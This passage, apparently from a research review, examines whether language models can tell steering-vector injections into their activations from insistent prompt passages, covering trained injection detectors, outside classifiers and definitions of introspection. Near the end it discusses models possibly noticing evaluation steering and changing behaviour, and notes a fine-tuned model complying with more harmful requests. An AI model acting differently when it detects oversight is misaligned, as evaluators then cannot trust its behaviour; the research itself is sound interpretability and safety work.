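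Edits don't have to be oversized, though. Shih and colleagues also trained models to track a state through a series of moves and write it down after each one. They then edited the model's internal representation of one written symbol, using the average difference between its two possible values, without changing the text. The model applied the next move to the edited value 80% of the time in one version of the task and 91% in the other, compared with about 2% for control edits of the same rank. Apparently, a model can treat an edit as if it were text when the edit matches how the model stores that information.

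### Thinking about aquariums on request

A prompt can also produce the kind of internal state that researchers usually create by injection. Lindsey asked Claude models to write a given sentence while thinking about an unrelated word, such as "aquariums". He then measured how closely the activations on the written sentence aligned with the word's concept vector, which he made by the same method as in his injection experiments.

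When Opus 4.1 was told to think about aquariums, the concept was strongly present about two thirds of the way up the network, although the sentence had nothing to do with aquariums. The concept was weaker when the model was told not to think about the word, but usually still above the level for unrelated words. Promising a reward for thinking about it worked about as well as a direct instruction. When the prompt only mentioned the word, the difference between positive and negative wordings was much smaller or absent.

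The concept, which came from the prompt, spiked on particular tokens, much as Heyman and Vandeputte found with sycophancy. It was still present at the last layer in the Claude 3 models, but in the newer Opus 4.1 it had faded to the normal level by then, so it left no mark on the sentence the model wrote.

A detector that looked only for the aquarium direction would respond both here and to an injection. Lindsey's measure compares the directions of vectors and ignores their length, so an injection could still differ in length or in how evenly it covers the tokens. In this experiment, he measured activations and didn't ask the models whether someone had put the thought there.

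How alike the two states look also depends on where the injected vector came from. In *Where Steering Signals Come From*, Ye, Ran and colleagues (2026) varied only the text used to make the vectors. Vectors taken from the last token of a prompt, just before the model would start answering as instructed, succeeded 48% of the time on average, compared with 20% for vectors averaged over answers that already showed the behaviour. Ye and colleagues conclude that good steering vectors capture what the model is about to do.

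Singh and colleagues took their vector from the word "sushi" in a request about sushi, where the model has just read the word. Their gaslight passage should leave the model about to talk about sushi. Any difference between their two kinds of trial may therefore come partly from the difference between having read a word and preparing to say it. Taking the vector from the end of the gaslight passage would make the test harder and fairer.

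### What an outside classifier could tell

Someone who has the model's weights and the text can always detect an injection by running the same text without one and checking whether the activations differ by more than rounding error. The model can't make this comparison because it runs only once, and the layers above the injection receive only the sum of the original activations and the injected vector.

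A classifier given only the activations is in a position more like the model's. *SteeringFrames* (2026) tested one in a vision-language model with 7 billion parameters. It manipulated the model through the input, using frames that were added to pictures and trained to move the activations in a chosen direction. A classifier that monitored that direction flagged 91% to 100% of prompts with a trained frame, at a threshold that allowed 5% false alarms. It flagged at most 7% of prompts with random noise of the same size.

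That detector picks up steering well but is poor at identifying its source, because a vector injected along the same direction would presumably trigger it too. To distinguish a prompt from an injected vector, a classifier would need other cues, such as the size of the change or its pattern over tokens and layers. An experimenter could remove those cues by designing the injection to reproduce those features of a prompt's effect.

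None of these studies trained a classifier to distinguish injection trials from gaslight trials. Such a classifier would probably do well just by detecting the gaslight passage in the activations of the earlier tokens. To avoid that, an experiment would need to use the same passages with and without an injection, and test the classifier on concepts and passages it hadn't seen in training.

### Whether the model uses the difference

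Even if such a classifier worked, the model might not use what the classifier detected, because the information that is easiest to read from outside is usually not what later layers respond to most strongly. *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions* (2026) compares the direction that best reveals whether a concept is present with the direction that best changes the model's behaviour. For truthfulness and sentiment, the two differed in 59 of 60 combinations of layer, model and concept.

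A model may make little use of a difference in its activations. In the three-way test, for example, Llama-3.1-70B's answers on injection trials were split nearly evenly, although its activations very likely differed from those on gaslight trials, if only because the text was different.

A researcher could test directly whether the model uses such a difference when it answers. They would first find a direction that separates prompt-manipulation trials from injection trials, preferably by taking the difference between their average activations, since the best direction for a classifier may be a poor one for steering. They would then shift the activations along that direction on injection trials and see whether "prompt manipulation" answers turn into "injection" answers. If both kinds of report became more common, the direction would only be making the model more likely to report something,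 as happened with Gemma under one of Khezresmaeilzadeh and colleagues' picture prompts.

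## Can models be trained to tell the two apart?

Singh and colleagues expect that models can be trained to tell a prompt manipulation from a change to their internal activations. They tested models without special training because fine-tuning (further training on a narrower set of examples) might install a mechanism that works only for the task at hand. Several groups have trained models to report injections, but none included trials with a prompt manipulation and no injection, so their results are only indirect evidence.

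### Training a model to notice steering

Fonseca Rivera and Africa fine-tuned seven models with 7 to 70 billion parameters by training an adapter, a comparatively small set of extra weights, without changing the original weights. For each of 500 concepts, they made a steering vector and added it at the last token of the prompt, about two thirds of the way through the network. The model then answered questions such as "Do you detect any injected thoughts?"

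In half of these training examples, the researchers injected a concept and trained the model to name it. In another quarter, the prompt suggested a different concept from the injected one. Of the rest, half used random vectors and half had no injection. The researchers mixed in an equal number of ordinary instructions to preserve the models' other abilities.

They then tested the models on 121 new concepts, including Swahili words and chess notation. Qwen2.5-32B detected 95.5% of the injections, up from 7.9% before training, and named the concept 71.2% of the time. Llama 3 8B improved much less, from 8.1% to 43.3%. No model gave a false alarm on the 125 control trials, though the true false-alarm rate could be as high as about 2.4%.

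The researchers also checked whether text could mislead a trained Gemma 2 9B. When they told the model in the prompt that they were injecting one concept but injected another, it named the injected concept on 89% of trials. In a second check, they told the model in the system prompt that it was discussing one topic while they injected a different one. Accuracy fell to 70% because the model missed injections, but it never named the topic from the text.

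This is mildly encouraging, but all of these trials included an injection. No detection trial combined a passage that pushed the model toward a topic with unedited activations, so we don't know whether the trained models would give false alarms on gaslight trials.

### What the trained detector responds to

Fonseca Rivera and Africa use a standard statistical model to explain why detection should be learnable. Let H be the activation at the injection point, μ(x) the average activation to expect for a prompt like x, and Σ the way activations normally vary around that average. The best test for an added vector v is whether this score exceeds a threshold:

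s = vᵀ Σ⁻¹ (H − μ(x))

The score measures how far the activation has moved along v from where it would be with the prompt alone. It gives less weight to directions in which activations normally vary a lot. An injection of strength α raises the score by α√(vᵀΣ⁻¹v) standard deviations, so detection should improve sharply once α is large enough. In Gemma 2 9B, the detection rate rose from 0% at a strength of 0.5 to 56% at 1 and 94% at 2.

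For prompt manipulations, the important term is μ(x). Suppose activations along the sushi direction average 0 for ordinary prompts, with a standard deviation of 1. A passage about sushi raises the average to 4, and an injection adds 4. A detector that compares the activation with 0 gives a score of 4 to both the passage alone and the injection alone. A detector that compares it with the average for the prompt at hand gives 0 to the passage and 4 to the injection. Only the second detector can tell them apart, and the training data did not require the models to learn it.

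The trained detector also works less well on vectors that differ more from those it was trained on. The researchers computed new vectors by other methods, scaled them to the same length, and measured their cosine similarity to the training vectors (1 means the same direction, 0 means at right angles). Gemma detected 96% of vectors with a similarity of 0.91 and 64% of those with a similarity of 0.70. For three methods whose vectors had similarities below 0.3, it detected between 1% and 9%.

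Fonseca Rivera and Africa conclude that the model learned to recognise certain directions rather than anomalies in general. Their training partly ensured this, because it taught the models to answer no to random vectors. Adding a random vector also changes the activations, so these examples taught the models to deny real tampering whenever it carried no concept. Training a model to report any tampering would require teaching it to answer yes to random vectors.

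To see how the detector works, the researchers compared Gemma's activations with and without an injection at each layer. Just after the injection, the changes caused by different concepts had a similarity of about 0.2 to a shared "detection direction". By the last layer, the similarity had risen to about 0.75. A single linear map, fitted on other concepts, predicted the final change well from the injected vector. Adding the predicted change directly at the last layer made Gemma as likely to report an injection as a normal injection did, while adding the original vector there had no such effect.

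The untrained model already transforms injected vectors in a similar way, but toward a direction that doesn't trigger a report. Training seems to have redirected this existing processing. That fits Macar and colleagues' finding that a single trained vector greatly improved detection in another Gemma model.

### What the training cost

Gemma 2 9B's score fell from 73.9% to 51.1% on MMLU, a test of general knowledge, and from 82.8% to 13.0% on school mathematics problems. Shrinking the adapter's weights by a tenth recovered some of the loss and preserved detection. The Qwen models' scores fell less, even without this adjustment.

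Detecting steering didn't help the models resist it. When the researchers injected vectors that favoured a particular wrong answer to a factual question, the trained Gemma gave that answer 39.6% of the time, compared with 14.1% before training. All five models in this test became easier to steer, partly because untrained models often produced gibberish at high steering strengths, while trained models stayed fluent and gave the wrong answer.

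After training, Qwen2.5-32B also complied with 23% of harmful requests without any steering, up from 1%. Even light fine-tuning on unrelated material can weaken refusals, so the increase may have little to do with detection. Comparing it with models fine-tuned on something else would help settle this.

### Training a model to find the injection

In *Introspection Fine-Tuning (IFT)*, Hahami, Sinha and Jain avoided the general push toward answering "yes" by training small models to find which of ten sentences had received an injection.

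Averaged over all layers and strengths, a Llama model with 1 billion parameters improved from 9.6%, about chance, to 60.6%. The larger models gained less, going from 14.4% to 34.7% with 3 billion parameters and from 16.8% to 28.3% with 8 billion. Injecting at a random layer in each training example worked much better than always using the same layer, which gave the smallest model only 28.2%. Training on random vectors gave it 14.9%. General abilities suffered less than in Fonseca Rivera and Africa's experiment, with the smallest model's MMLU score falling from 49.1% to 46.7%.

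Hahami and colleagues also report that the training carried over to a task it didn't include, picking the sentence with the stronger of two injections. The smallest model's average rose from 30.2% to as much as 52.2%, but guessing would score 50%. The researchers swapped the two strengths between the sentences, so a model that always chose the first sentence would also score 50%. The 30.2% score suggests that the smallest model tended to pick the weaker injection before training, and the training may mostly have removed that tendency. The larger models stayed below 50% on average. At its best combination of layer and strength, the smallest model reached 100%, compared with 49.9% before training, so some of the gain may be real.

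Locating an injection may also require less than it seems to. In *A Closer Look at Language Model Introspection*, Rubin, Timmel and colleagues (2026) trained a linear probe, a simple classifier outside the model, to identify which of nine sentences had been altered, based on the activation at the end of the prompt. With strong injections at the first layer, the probe was right 98.3% of the time very early in the training of OLMo 3 32B, when the model's own answers were still no better than chance. By the end of the first main stage of training and its extensions, the probe reached 99.1%, and the model, which had not been trained on injections, reached 89.6%.

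The probe even scored 37.2% on the network's random starting weights, compared with 11.1% for guessing. Attention carries a trace of the injection to later tokens before any training. Fine-tuning on this task may only teach a model to detect that trace, without enabling it to distinguish a change caused by a prompt from one caused by a researcher.

### Accurate reports that bypass the state

A model can also learn to give accurate reports that don't depend on the state they describe. *Tests of LLM introspection need to rule out causal bypassing* (Morris and Plunkett, 2025) calls this causal bypassing. Suppose a researcher adds a vector that makes a model prefer risky choices, and the model then reports that it prefers risk. If the vector also makes the word "risky" more likely, the model would have given the same report even if its preferences hadn't changed. Morris and Plunkett argue that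 reports that depend on the state are more valuable for safety, because a model's stored beliefs about itself may be wrong in situations that training didn't cover.

Bypassing is harder to define when the model reports the injection itself. In Fonseca Rivera and Africa's trained Gemma, injecting an "anger" vector causes a change that, by the last layer, strongly favours "Yes" over "No". The report does depend on the altered activation, but a prompt that moved the activation in the same way would produce the same "Yes" through the same mechanism.

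According to Rubin and colleagues' summary, *Interventional Training Reduces Causal Bypass in In-Context Introspection* (Tang, Kim and colleagues, 2026) found that a model can report an internal signal accurately by relying on other information correlated with it, and that training on interventions reduces this reliance. This is probably because an intervention changes the signal without changing the correlated information, so a model that relies on that information gets the intervention examples wrong.

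In *Identifying Introspection From the Inside*, Atkinson, Plunkett and Bau (2026) propose a way to check a trained model for a related problem. They fine-tuned Qwen3-32B to make choices for fictitious characters with hidden preferences, such as how much a character cares about a washing machine's noise and price. They never trained it to describe those preferences. Early in training, the model's choices already matched the preferences well, but its descriptions correlated with its choices at only about 0.25. The correlation later rose to 0.83.

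The researchers then scored how much each part of the adapter mattered for choosing and for describing. Across 32 pairs of models, the two sets of scores had an average similarity of 0.34 in models with accurate descriptions and 0.08 in models without them. This is evidence that accurate descriptions and choices share a cause. A similar measurement could show whether a model trained on the three-way test uses different parts of the network to report injections and prompt manipulations.

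### Learning from examples in the prompt

A model can also learn a task from worked examples in its prompt, with no change to its weights. In a self-published study of five open-weight models, researchers repeated a short phrase over several turns of a conversation and injected a concept at an early, middle or late layer while the model read each copy. They filled in the right label after every copy except the last, which the model had to label itself. The concept injected during the last copy hadn't appeared in the examples.

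With enough examples, all five models did better than guessing, and Qwen3-32B and Gemma-4-31B were nearly perfect. These two did about as well when they had to label an injection's strength as low, medium or high. In another task, the models had to add two numbers and double the answer only if they detected a particular injected emotion. The same two did best, although Gemma was much better with anger and joy than with fear and disgust.

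The text of the layer and strength tasks gives no clue to the answer. This avoids a flaw in earlier work of this kind, where models learned to predict labels that researchers had derived from the models' own activations on various sentences. Singh and colleagues showed that classifiers given only the input predicted those labels just as well.

The layer task comes closest to testing whether a model can tell how a change entered the network. Early injections resemble changes to the text, so a model that can tell them from late ones has some of the information it would need to tell a prompt manipulation from a change to its activations. The same format could include prompt manipulations, with a few labelled examples of each kind of intervention.

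Examples can mislead a model too. In *Self-Reports Do Not Identify Self-Models*, Konrad kept an intervention on the activations fixed and changed the examples in the prompt. Examples from the wrong source shifted three models' reports toward the answers in those examples. The shift was smaller when the prompt explicitly tied the report to the intervention. A model that passed the three-way test after seeing examples would therefore need a second test with different or misleading ones.

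### What a trained success would show

A model trained on the three-way test could get every answer right while detecting only that something was wrong. It could then check the prompt for an insistent passage, and report a prompt manipulation if it found one and a change to its activations if it didn't. The absence of a passage is the kind of correlated information that Tang and colleagues' training is meant to make models ignore.

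Adding trials with both a passage and an injection would expose this shortcut. A model that used it would answer "prompt manipulation" with or without the injection, but the correct answer with the injection would be "both". Because the text would be the same either way, the model would have to detect whether its activations had changed more than the passage alone would change them. This is the comparison with μ(x) in Fonseca Rivera and Africa's formula.

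Even then, the model might have learned to recognise only the researchers' own vectors. *All Quiet on the Neural Front* (Ferrara, 2026) gives a reason to worry about this. Ferrara injected a direction associated with descriptions of pain while models worked on neutral tasks. Without training to report it, Qwen2.5-32B never named pain in 2,880 trials. Ferrara then trained adapters for models with 7 and 8 billion parameters, using identical text with and without the injection. With these adapters, the models correctly named the injected state on all 40 tasks held back for testing. But when Ferrara tested adapters on states they hadn't been trained on, the models often reported nothing or named a similar state from training.

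Some trained reports generalise further. Singh and colleagues describe an experiment by Plunkett, Morris and colleagues (2025), who gave GPT-4o hidden preferences and then trained it to describe some of them accurately. Its descriptions also improved for preferences it already had in areas that neither round of training covered, where their correlation with its choices rose from 0.46 to 0.71. These preferences are lasting, though, and a model may have stored facts about them, whereas an injection lasts for a single answer.

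A convincing test would use concepts, layers and kinds of vector that were not used in training, including injections designed to imitate the effect of a prompt. Success would show that the activations contain usable information about the source of a change and that a model can learn to report that source. It wouldn't show that models had this ability before training, or that the earlier reports from Claude and Llama depended on it.

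### Evaluations that use steering

Safety researchers sometimes steer a model during an evaluation, for example to suppress its awareness that it is being tested, and treat the resulting behaviour as typical of ordinary use. This assumes that the model doesn't notice the steering. Fonseca Rivera and Africa warn that the assumption may not last, because a model that notices could change its behaviour. The arithmetic task shows that models can make an answer depend on an injected concept without writing any reasoning. A different problem arises if a model confuses prompt manipulation with steering. If developers relied on it to report tampering, an insistent user could set off a false alarm, and the developers wouldn't know whether to inspect the activations or the conversation.

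## What would passing the test show about self-monitoring?

Even if a model passed the three-way test with every known shortcut blocked, researchers could still disagree about whether it monitors itself. Singh and colleagues argue that self-monitoring requires both privileged access to the model's internal states and second-order computation, meaning processing that represents something about the model's own first-order states, such as its reading of a sentence about sushi.

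### What the text can't supply

People have privileged access to their hunger. *In-Context Neurofeedback* (2026) points out that you know whether you are hungry without observing your own behaviour, while everyone else needs outside evidence. Singh and colleagues define the equivalent condition for models using mutual information, I(A; B), which measures in bits how much knowing A reduces uncertainty about B. If t is the text, h the activations and y the correct answer, I(t; y) should be low and I(h; y) should be high.

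The two-way format meets this condition by design. If a researcher injects a concept on a random half of the trials, the text carries no information about the correct answer, while the activations can carry up to one bit.

In the three-way test, the text supplies part of the answer because anyone can see whether the prompt contains a manipulation. With equal numbers of each kind of trial, the correct answer carries 1.58 bits of information, 0.92 of which are in the text. Someone with only the transcripts could identify every gaslight trial, guess on the others and score 67% on average. Only a score above that threshold requires access to activations. Llama-3.1-70B scored about 45% with the conversational prompt, below that threshold.

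Experiments with labels derived from a model's own activations don't clearly meet the condition. In one, by Steinmetz Yalon and colleagues, the prompt contradicted a fact the model knew, for example by saying that Fiat made a car actually made by Nissan. The researchers measured how strongly the activations represented each answer and sorted the results into three levels. They then gave the model 30 labelled examples and asked it to predict the level for a new question. They took success as a sign that the model was monitoring its own beliefs.

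Singh and colleagues trained a linear classifier on the same labels but gave it only the embeddings of the two names, which are the lists of numbers the model looks up before any layer runs. On a balanced test set, where guessing scores 33%, Llama 3 70B correctly predicted the level for the false answer 39% of the time, and the classifier did so 54% of the time. For the true answer, the model scored 47% and the classifier 50%. The comparison is uneven because the classifier learned from 450 questions and the model from 30. But it shows that someone could predict these labels from the names alone, so the model's success isn't evidence that it used information about its activations.

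In another experiment of this type, the labels came from a direction in activation space that separates descriptions of right and wrong actions. Singh and colleagues shuffled the moral labels before computing the direction, so it was still a real direction but had no obvious meaning. The models then did little better than always choosing the more common label. An arbitrary direction may be harder to learn from examples, so this result removes evidence for introspection but doesn't show that the models lack it.

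The condition that the label have low mutual information with the text can't be taken quite literally. A model computes its activations from the text using fixed weights, so anyone with the weights could recover a label based on those activations by running the model again. "Low" has to mean that the label is hard to get from the text without repeating the model's computation. Injections avoid this problem because the injected vector doesn't come from the text.

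### A rule that passes without self-monitoring

A language model can easily have privileged access, because everything it computes after looking up the tokens depends on its activations. When a model classifies a film review as positive, it uses its internal representation of the review, but nobody concludes that it is introspecting. Singh and colleagues argue that predicting a label defined by activations is not in itself introspection either. They make the same point about models trained to explain activations. These models explain their own activations better than other models can, but this may only show that a model works best with the representations it developed in training.

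A similar gap exists in people. Electrical stimulation of the visual cortex can make someone see a flash of light in a dark room. Their report depends on a brain state that nobody could infer from the room, but they are reporting what they seem to see, not the state of their visual cortex. Similarly, a model that treats an injected vector as if it were odd text could be reporting what the text seems to contain, not the state of its activations.

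In the revised version of their paper, Singh and colleagues give an even simpler example. Imagine a program that measures the length (norm) of an activation and prints "my activations were altered" when it exceeds a threshold. Such a program could detect injections very well. If the vector is at right angles to the activation, the new length is

‖h + αv‖ = √(‖h‖² + α²)

Adding a vector three times as long as the activation, at the low end of what Zou and colleagues used, makes the activation about 3.2 times as long. With a suitable threshold, the program would almost never be wrong. If it also searched the prompt for an insistent passage, it could pass the three-way test. But its message contains the word "my" only because a programmer put it there, and nothing in the program represents an activation as one of the program's own states.

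Real models don't seem to follow this rule, since they report random vectors much less often than concept vectors of the same length. They could still rely on some other signature that happens to accompany injections, and we couldn't determine which one from a correct answer.

It is less clear why measuring a length doesn't count as monitoring. Singh and colleagues define a second-order process as one whose input is a representation of another computation in the same system, and one could describe the length of an activation as such a representation. They also need to distinguish measuring a state from representing it as one's own. *Skepticism about Introspection in LLMs*, a philosophical essay, warns that this distinction may not always be sharp. An animal trained to call out when it sees red may be responding to a red apple or to its own experience of red, and one internal representation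 might represent both.

### Monitoring a state without knowing its cause

In the first version of their paper, Singh and colleagues said that second-order computation requires, at a minimum, the ability to tell injections from prompt manipulations. On that view, a model that fails the three-way test can't be monitoring itself. In the revised version, they treat this ability and second-order computation as separate.

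Someone with a song stuck in their head knows that they are imagining it, but may not know whether they heard it in a shop that morning. A model could likewise represent that it is thinking about sushi without knowing whether the thought came from the prompt or from a researcher's change to its activations. The length rule, by contrast, identifies the cause but doesn't represent the state as its own.

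| | Confuses injections with prompt manipulations | Tells them apart |
|---|---|---|
| Doesn't represent its own states | An alarm for anything unusual | The length rule with a check of the prompt |
| Represents its own states | A monitor that doesn't know causes | A monitor that also knows causes |

The test result determines a model's column in the table, while self-monitoring determines its row. Neither passing nor failing therefore shows whether a model monitors itself. Failing is still evidence against the narrower claim that models recognise changes to their activations as such.

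The columns may still provide some evidence about the rows. A pass would be more informative in a model that nobody had trained on injections. Such a model would have had no training pressure to learn a signature specific to them, so it would probably be using an ability it acquired for another purpose. That ability might still be just anomaly detection combined with careful reading.

How strongly failing the test counts against self-monitoring depends on how often a system that does monitor itself would know what caused its states. People often don't know what caused their own behaviour. The psychologists Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson argued in 1977 that people commonly explain their behaviour by citing causes that had nothing to do with it. If we don't take such mistakes to show that people can't introspect at all, we shouldn't draw that conclusion about a model that makes similar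 ones.

### Lindsey's four criteria

Lindsey has his own definition, which doesn't require a model to know causes. A report shows introspective awareness if it meets four criteria:

- **Accuracy.** The description of the internal state is true.
- **Grounding.** The description would change if the state changed. A model that calls itself a transformer is accurate, but the claim isn't grounded if the model merely learned it in training.
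- **Internality.** The state doesn't influence the report through the model's own earlier output. A model that works out that someone has tricked it into breaking its rules, by reading its strange replies, fails this criterion.
- **Metacognitive representation.** The report comes from an internal representation of the state, such as "a thought about love", and isn't just an urge to say "love" put into words.

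On a gaslight trial, a model that reports an injected thought about sushi is wrong about the injection, but it may be right that it is thinking about sushi, since the passage does produce a representation of sushi in its activations. Failing the three-way test therefore casts more doubt on models' reports of where a thought came from than on their reports of its topic.

The fourth criterion is closest to what Singh and colleagues mean by second-order computation, and Lindsey acknowledges that he doesn't demonstrate it directly. His indirect evidence is that the models said "yes" before they named the concept. But a mechanism that responded to odd content could also produce an early "yes" without representing a thought as a thought. Zou and colleagues adopt the same four criteria and also offer only indirect evidence for this one.

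Lindsey therefore calls the ability he found "functional", meaning that he is describing what the models can do. He writes that the most prosaic explanation is a collection of narrow circuits, some of which may borrow from processes unrelated to introspection. He also advises against drawing strong conclusions about consciousness. Under some theories consciousness requires metacognitive representations, while others give them no special role, so theorists would disagree about what even a clear demonstration of them implied.

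### Does an alarm count as introspection?

In *Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic*, Lederman and Mahowald count a model as introspecting if it detects an anomaly, even if it makes up what the anomaly is. They tentatively conclude that open-weight models seem able to introspect.

Singh and colleagues describe their disagreement with this work as a separate issue. Lederman and Mahowald ask whether detecting an injection includes knowing its content, while Singh and colleagues ask whether the detection is second-order at all. The answer to the second question depends largely on what the alarm represents. Calling it introspection seems reasonable if it represents that the model's own processing has gone wrong. But it may instead represent that the conversation contains something odd, in which case an injection sets it off by creating the appearance of odd text, much as stimulation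 creates the appearance of a flash. Gemma's false alarms on gaslight trials fit the second description well, but they don't exclude the first, because a strange passage can also disturb a model's processing.

### Comparing the model with an outsider

Another approach is to ask whether a model learns about itself more easily than anyone else could. In *Does It Make Sense to Speak of Introspection in Large Language Models?* (2025), Comşa and Shanahan propose a "lightweight" definition, which counts a report as introspective if it accurately describes an internal state and that state helped cause the report. In their example, a model judges its own temperature, a setting that controls how randomly it chooses each token, from a sentence it has just written.

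Song, Lederman and colleagues (2025), in *Privileged Self-Access Matters for Introspection in AI*, object that this would count too many things as introspection. Suppose a researcher takes a sleeping person's temperature and shows them the thermometer when they wake up. The person can say correctly whether they have a fever, and their body temperature caused the reading, but they haven't introspected. Song and colleagues instead require a process that gives more reliable information than any process an outsider "without special knowledge of the situation" could use with the same amount of computation or less.

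Song and colleagues tested whether four GPT and Gemini models could report their own temperature setting. The models nearly always reported a high temperature after writing a deliberately "crazy" sentence and a low one after writing a factual sentence, largely regardless of the real setting. They did no better than guessing at telling clearly high temperatures from clearly low ones, and they judged their own temperature no better than other models judged it.

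For injections, the answer under this definition depends on what the outsider can see. An outsider with only the transcript can't detect an injection, so any model that reliably detects injections has an advantage. An outsider who can read the activations could apply the length rule. For an activation with 8,192 entries, that takes about 16,000 arithmetic operations, while Llama-3.1-70B needs roughly 140 billion to process one token. A model that detects a fifth of strong injections would do much worse than this outsider.

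Song and colleagues anticipate part of this problem. They note that a shortcut to the value of one neuron intuitively wouldn't count as introspection, because the state is too low-level, and that their definition could exclude such states. The length of an activation is presumably low-level too. A thought about sushi is a better candidate for introspection, but the test would then have to compare how well the model and the outsider recognise the thought, rather than how well they detect an edit.

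Song and colleagues want introspection to tell developers something that an external check couldn't provide as easily. If a developer can measure the activations and only wants to know whether someone has edited them, a separate monitor may be easier and more reliable than asking the model.

### If self-knowledge is inference

Some philosophers doubt that people have an inner sense. Peter Carruthers argues that we interpret our own minds by the same methods we use to interpret other people's. Alex Byrne argues that we can often learn what we think by considering the subject itself. *Skepticism about Introspection in LLMs* gives the example of being asked whether you would say that Lincoln was the 14th president. To answer, you only have to think about Lincoln, not inspect your beliefs.

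On these accounts, a model would gain self-knowledge in an ordinary way if it noticed an unusual inclination towards sushi, found a passage about sushi in the prompt and concluded that the passage was responsible. This inference would count as self-monitoring, even though it seemed to bypass it. Singh and colleagues accept that such accounts exist, but regard this kind of self-knowledge as comparatively easy to achieve. They instead criticise the stronger claim that models have a dedicated capacity to inspect their own states.

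The lower standard makes the test easier to pass, but it also makes the existing failures look worse. A model could have an inner sense that gives it no information about causes. But a model that understands itself by inference should do best when the evidence is plainly visible, as it is on gaslight trials. Unless the models misunderstood the task, Llama's low score on those trials is stronger evidence against inferential self-knowledge than against an inner sense.

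### Why a signal might not be about the model

*Skepticism about Introspection in LLMs* gives several reasons to doubt that detection amounts to introspection, even in the functional sense. If a researcher pinches someone to find out whether they feel pain, "ouch" doesn't answer the question, because the pinch produces the exclamation directly. An injected vector might similarly produce a "yes", though the essay concedes that Lindsey's reworded question weakens this explanation.

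It also argues that a model could learn to detect odd combinations of ideas while representing them as facts about the writer. Detecting them helps predict text, because writers who say something strange often go on to correct or explain it. Most of the training text was written by others, so the model had little reason to connect the word "I" with its own processing. An internal signal of oddity would support introspection only if the model took it as information about itself, and a correct "yes" doesn't show that it did.

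According to the essay, there is also no reason to expect one introspective skill to lead to others. Researchers could probably train a model to count how often they had copied one token's residual stream to the next position, but that wouldn't teach it to report its preferences. Similarly, a model could get a perfect score on the three-way test by using a mechanism that is useless for anything else.

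### Evidence that would carry more weight

Researchers could start by separating injections from the signatures that usually accompany them. To rule out the length rule, they would need trials with a long activation and no injection, for example using text that naturally produces long activations. They would also need injections that leave the length unchanged, which they could make by rescaling the result:

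h ← ‖h‖ (h + αv) / ‖h + αv‖

A model that used length would give false alarms on the long activations and miss the rescaled injections. If a model did well on both kinds of trial, it couldn't be relying on length, but it might be using another signature. Controls like these rule out one shortcut at a time, and no set of them can rule out every shortcut.

Testing a model on other kinds of internal change could provide positive evidence of self-monitoring. Instead of adding a vector, a researcher could delete part of an activation, disable some attention heads or copy in activations from another conversation. A detector that had learned to recognize only steering vectors would probably miss these changes. A general anomaly detector would catch them but give the same report for each, so a model that could also describe how they differed would provide stronger evidence. The detectors researchers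 have trained so far often fail even on steering vectors made by an unfamiliar method.

The evidence for self-monitoring would also be stronger if a model used the signal for something other than answering the question about injections. Lindsey cites Kammerer and Frankish's definition of introspection as representing current mental states in a form the system can use to control its behaviour. A model that monitored itself might, without being trained to, lower its confidence in an answer that an injection had biased, or discount the injected concept and answer correctly. Fonseca Rivera and Africa's trained models instead became easier to steer as they got better at reporting the steering.

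Singh and colleagues argue that no behaviour would be enough to show self-monitoring without evidence about the mechanism. If monitoring is a separate process, researchers should be able to disrupt it while leaving intact the first-order processing it monitors. They suggest looking for the errors characteristic of each failure. The model gives a wrong answer when first-order processing fails, but when only the monitoring fails, the answer should still be right and the model's confidence should no longer match its accuracy.

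Researchers have so far found separations of a different kind. Lederman and Mahowald changed how often a model named the injected concept with much less effect on how often it detected the injection, which separates two parts of the report. Macar and colleagues found features that suppress reports in Gemma, work that Singh and colleagues call an important first step. But those features could belong to either a first-order anomaly detector or a monitor. To find out which, a researcher could disable them and test whether Gemma still detects an abrupt change of subject in ordinary text. If it doesn't, the features are part of how Gemma processes text. If it does but no longer reports injections, that would be better evidence for a separate process that monitors Gemma's own states.
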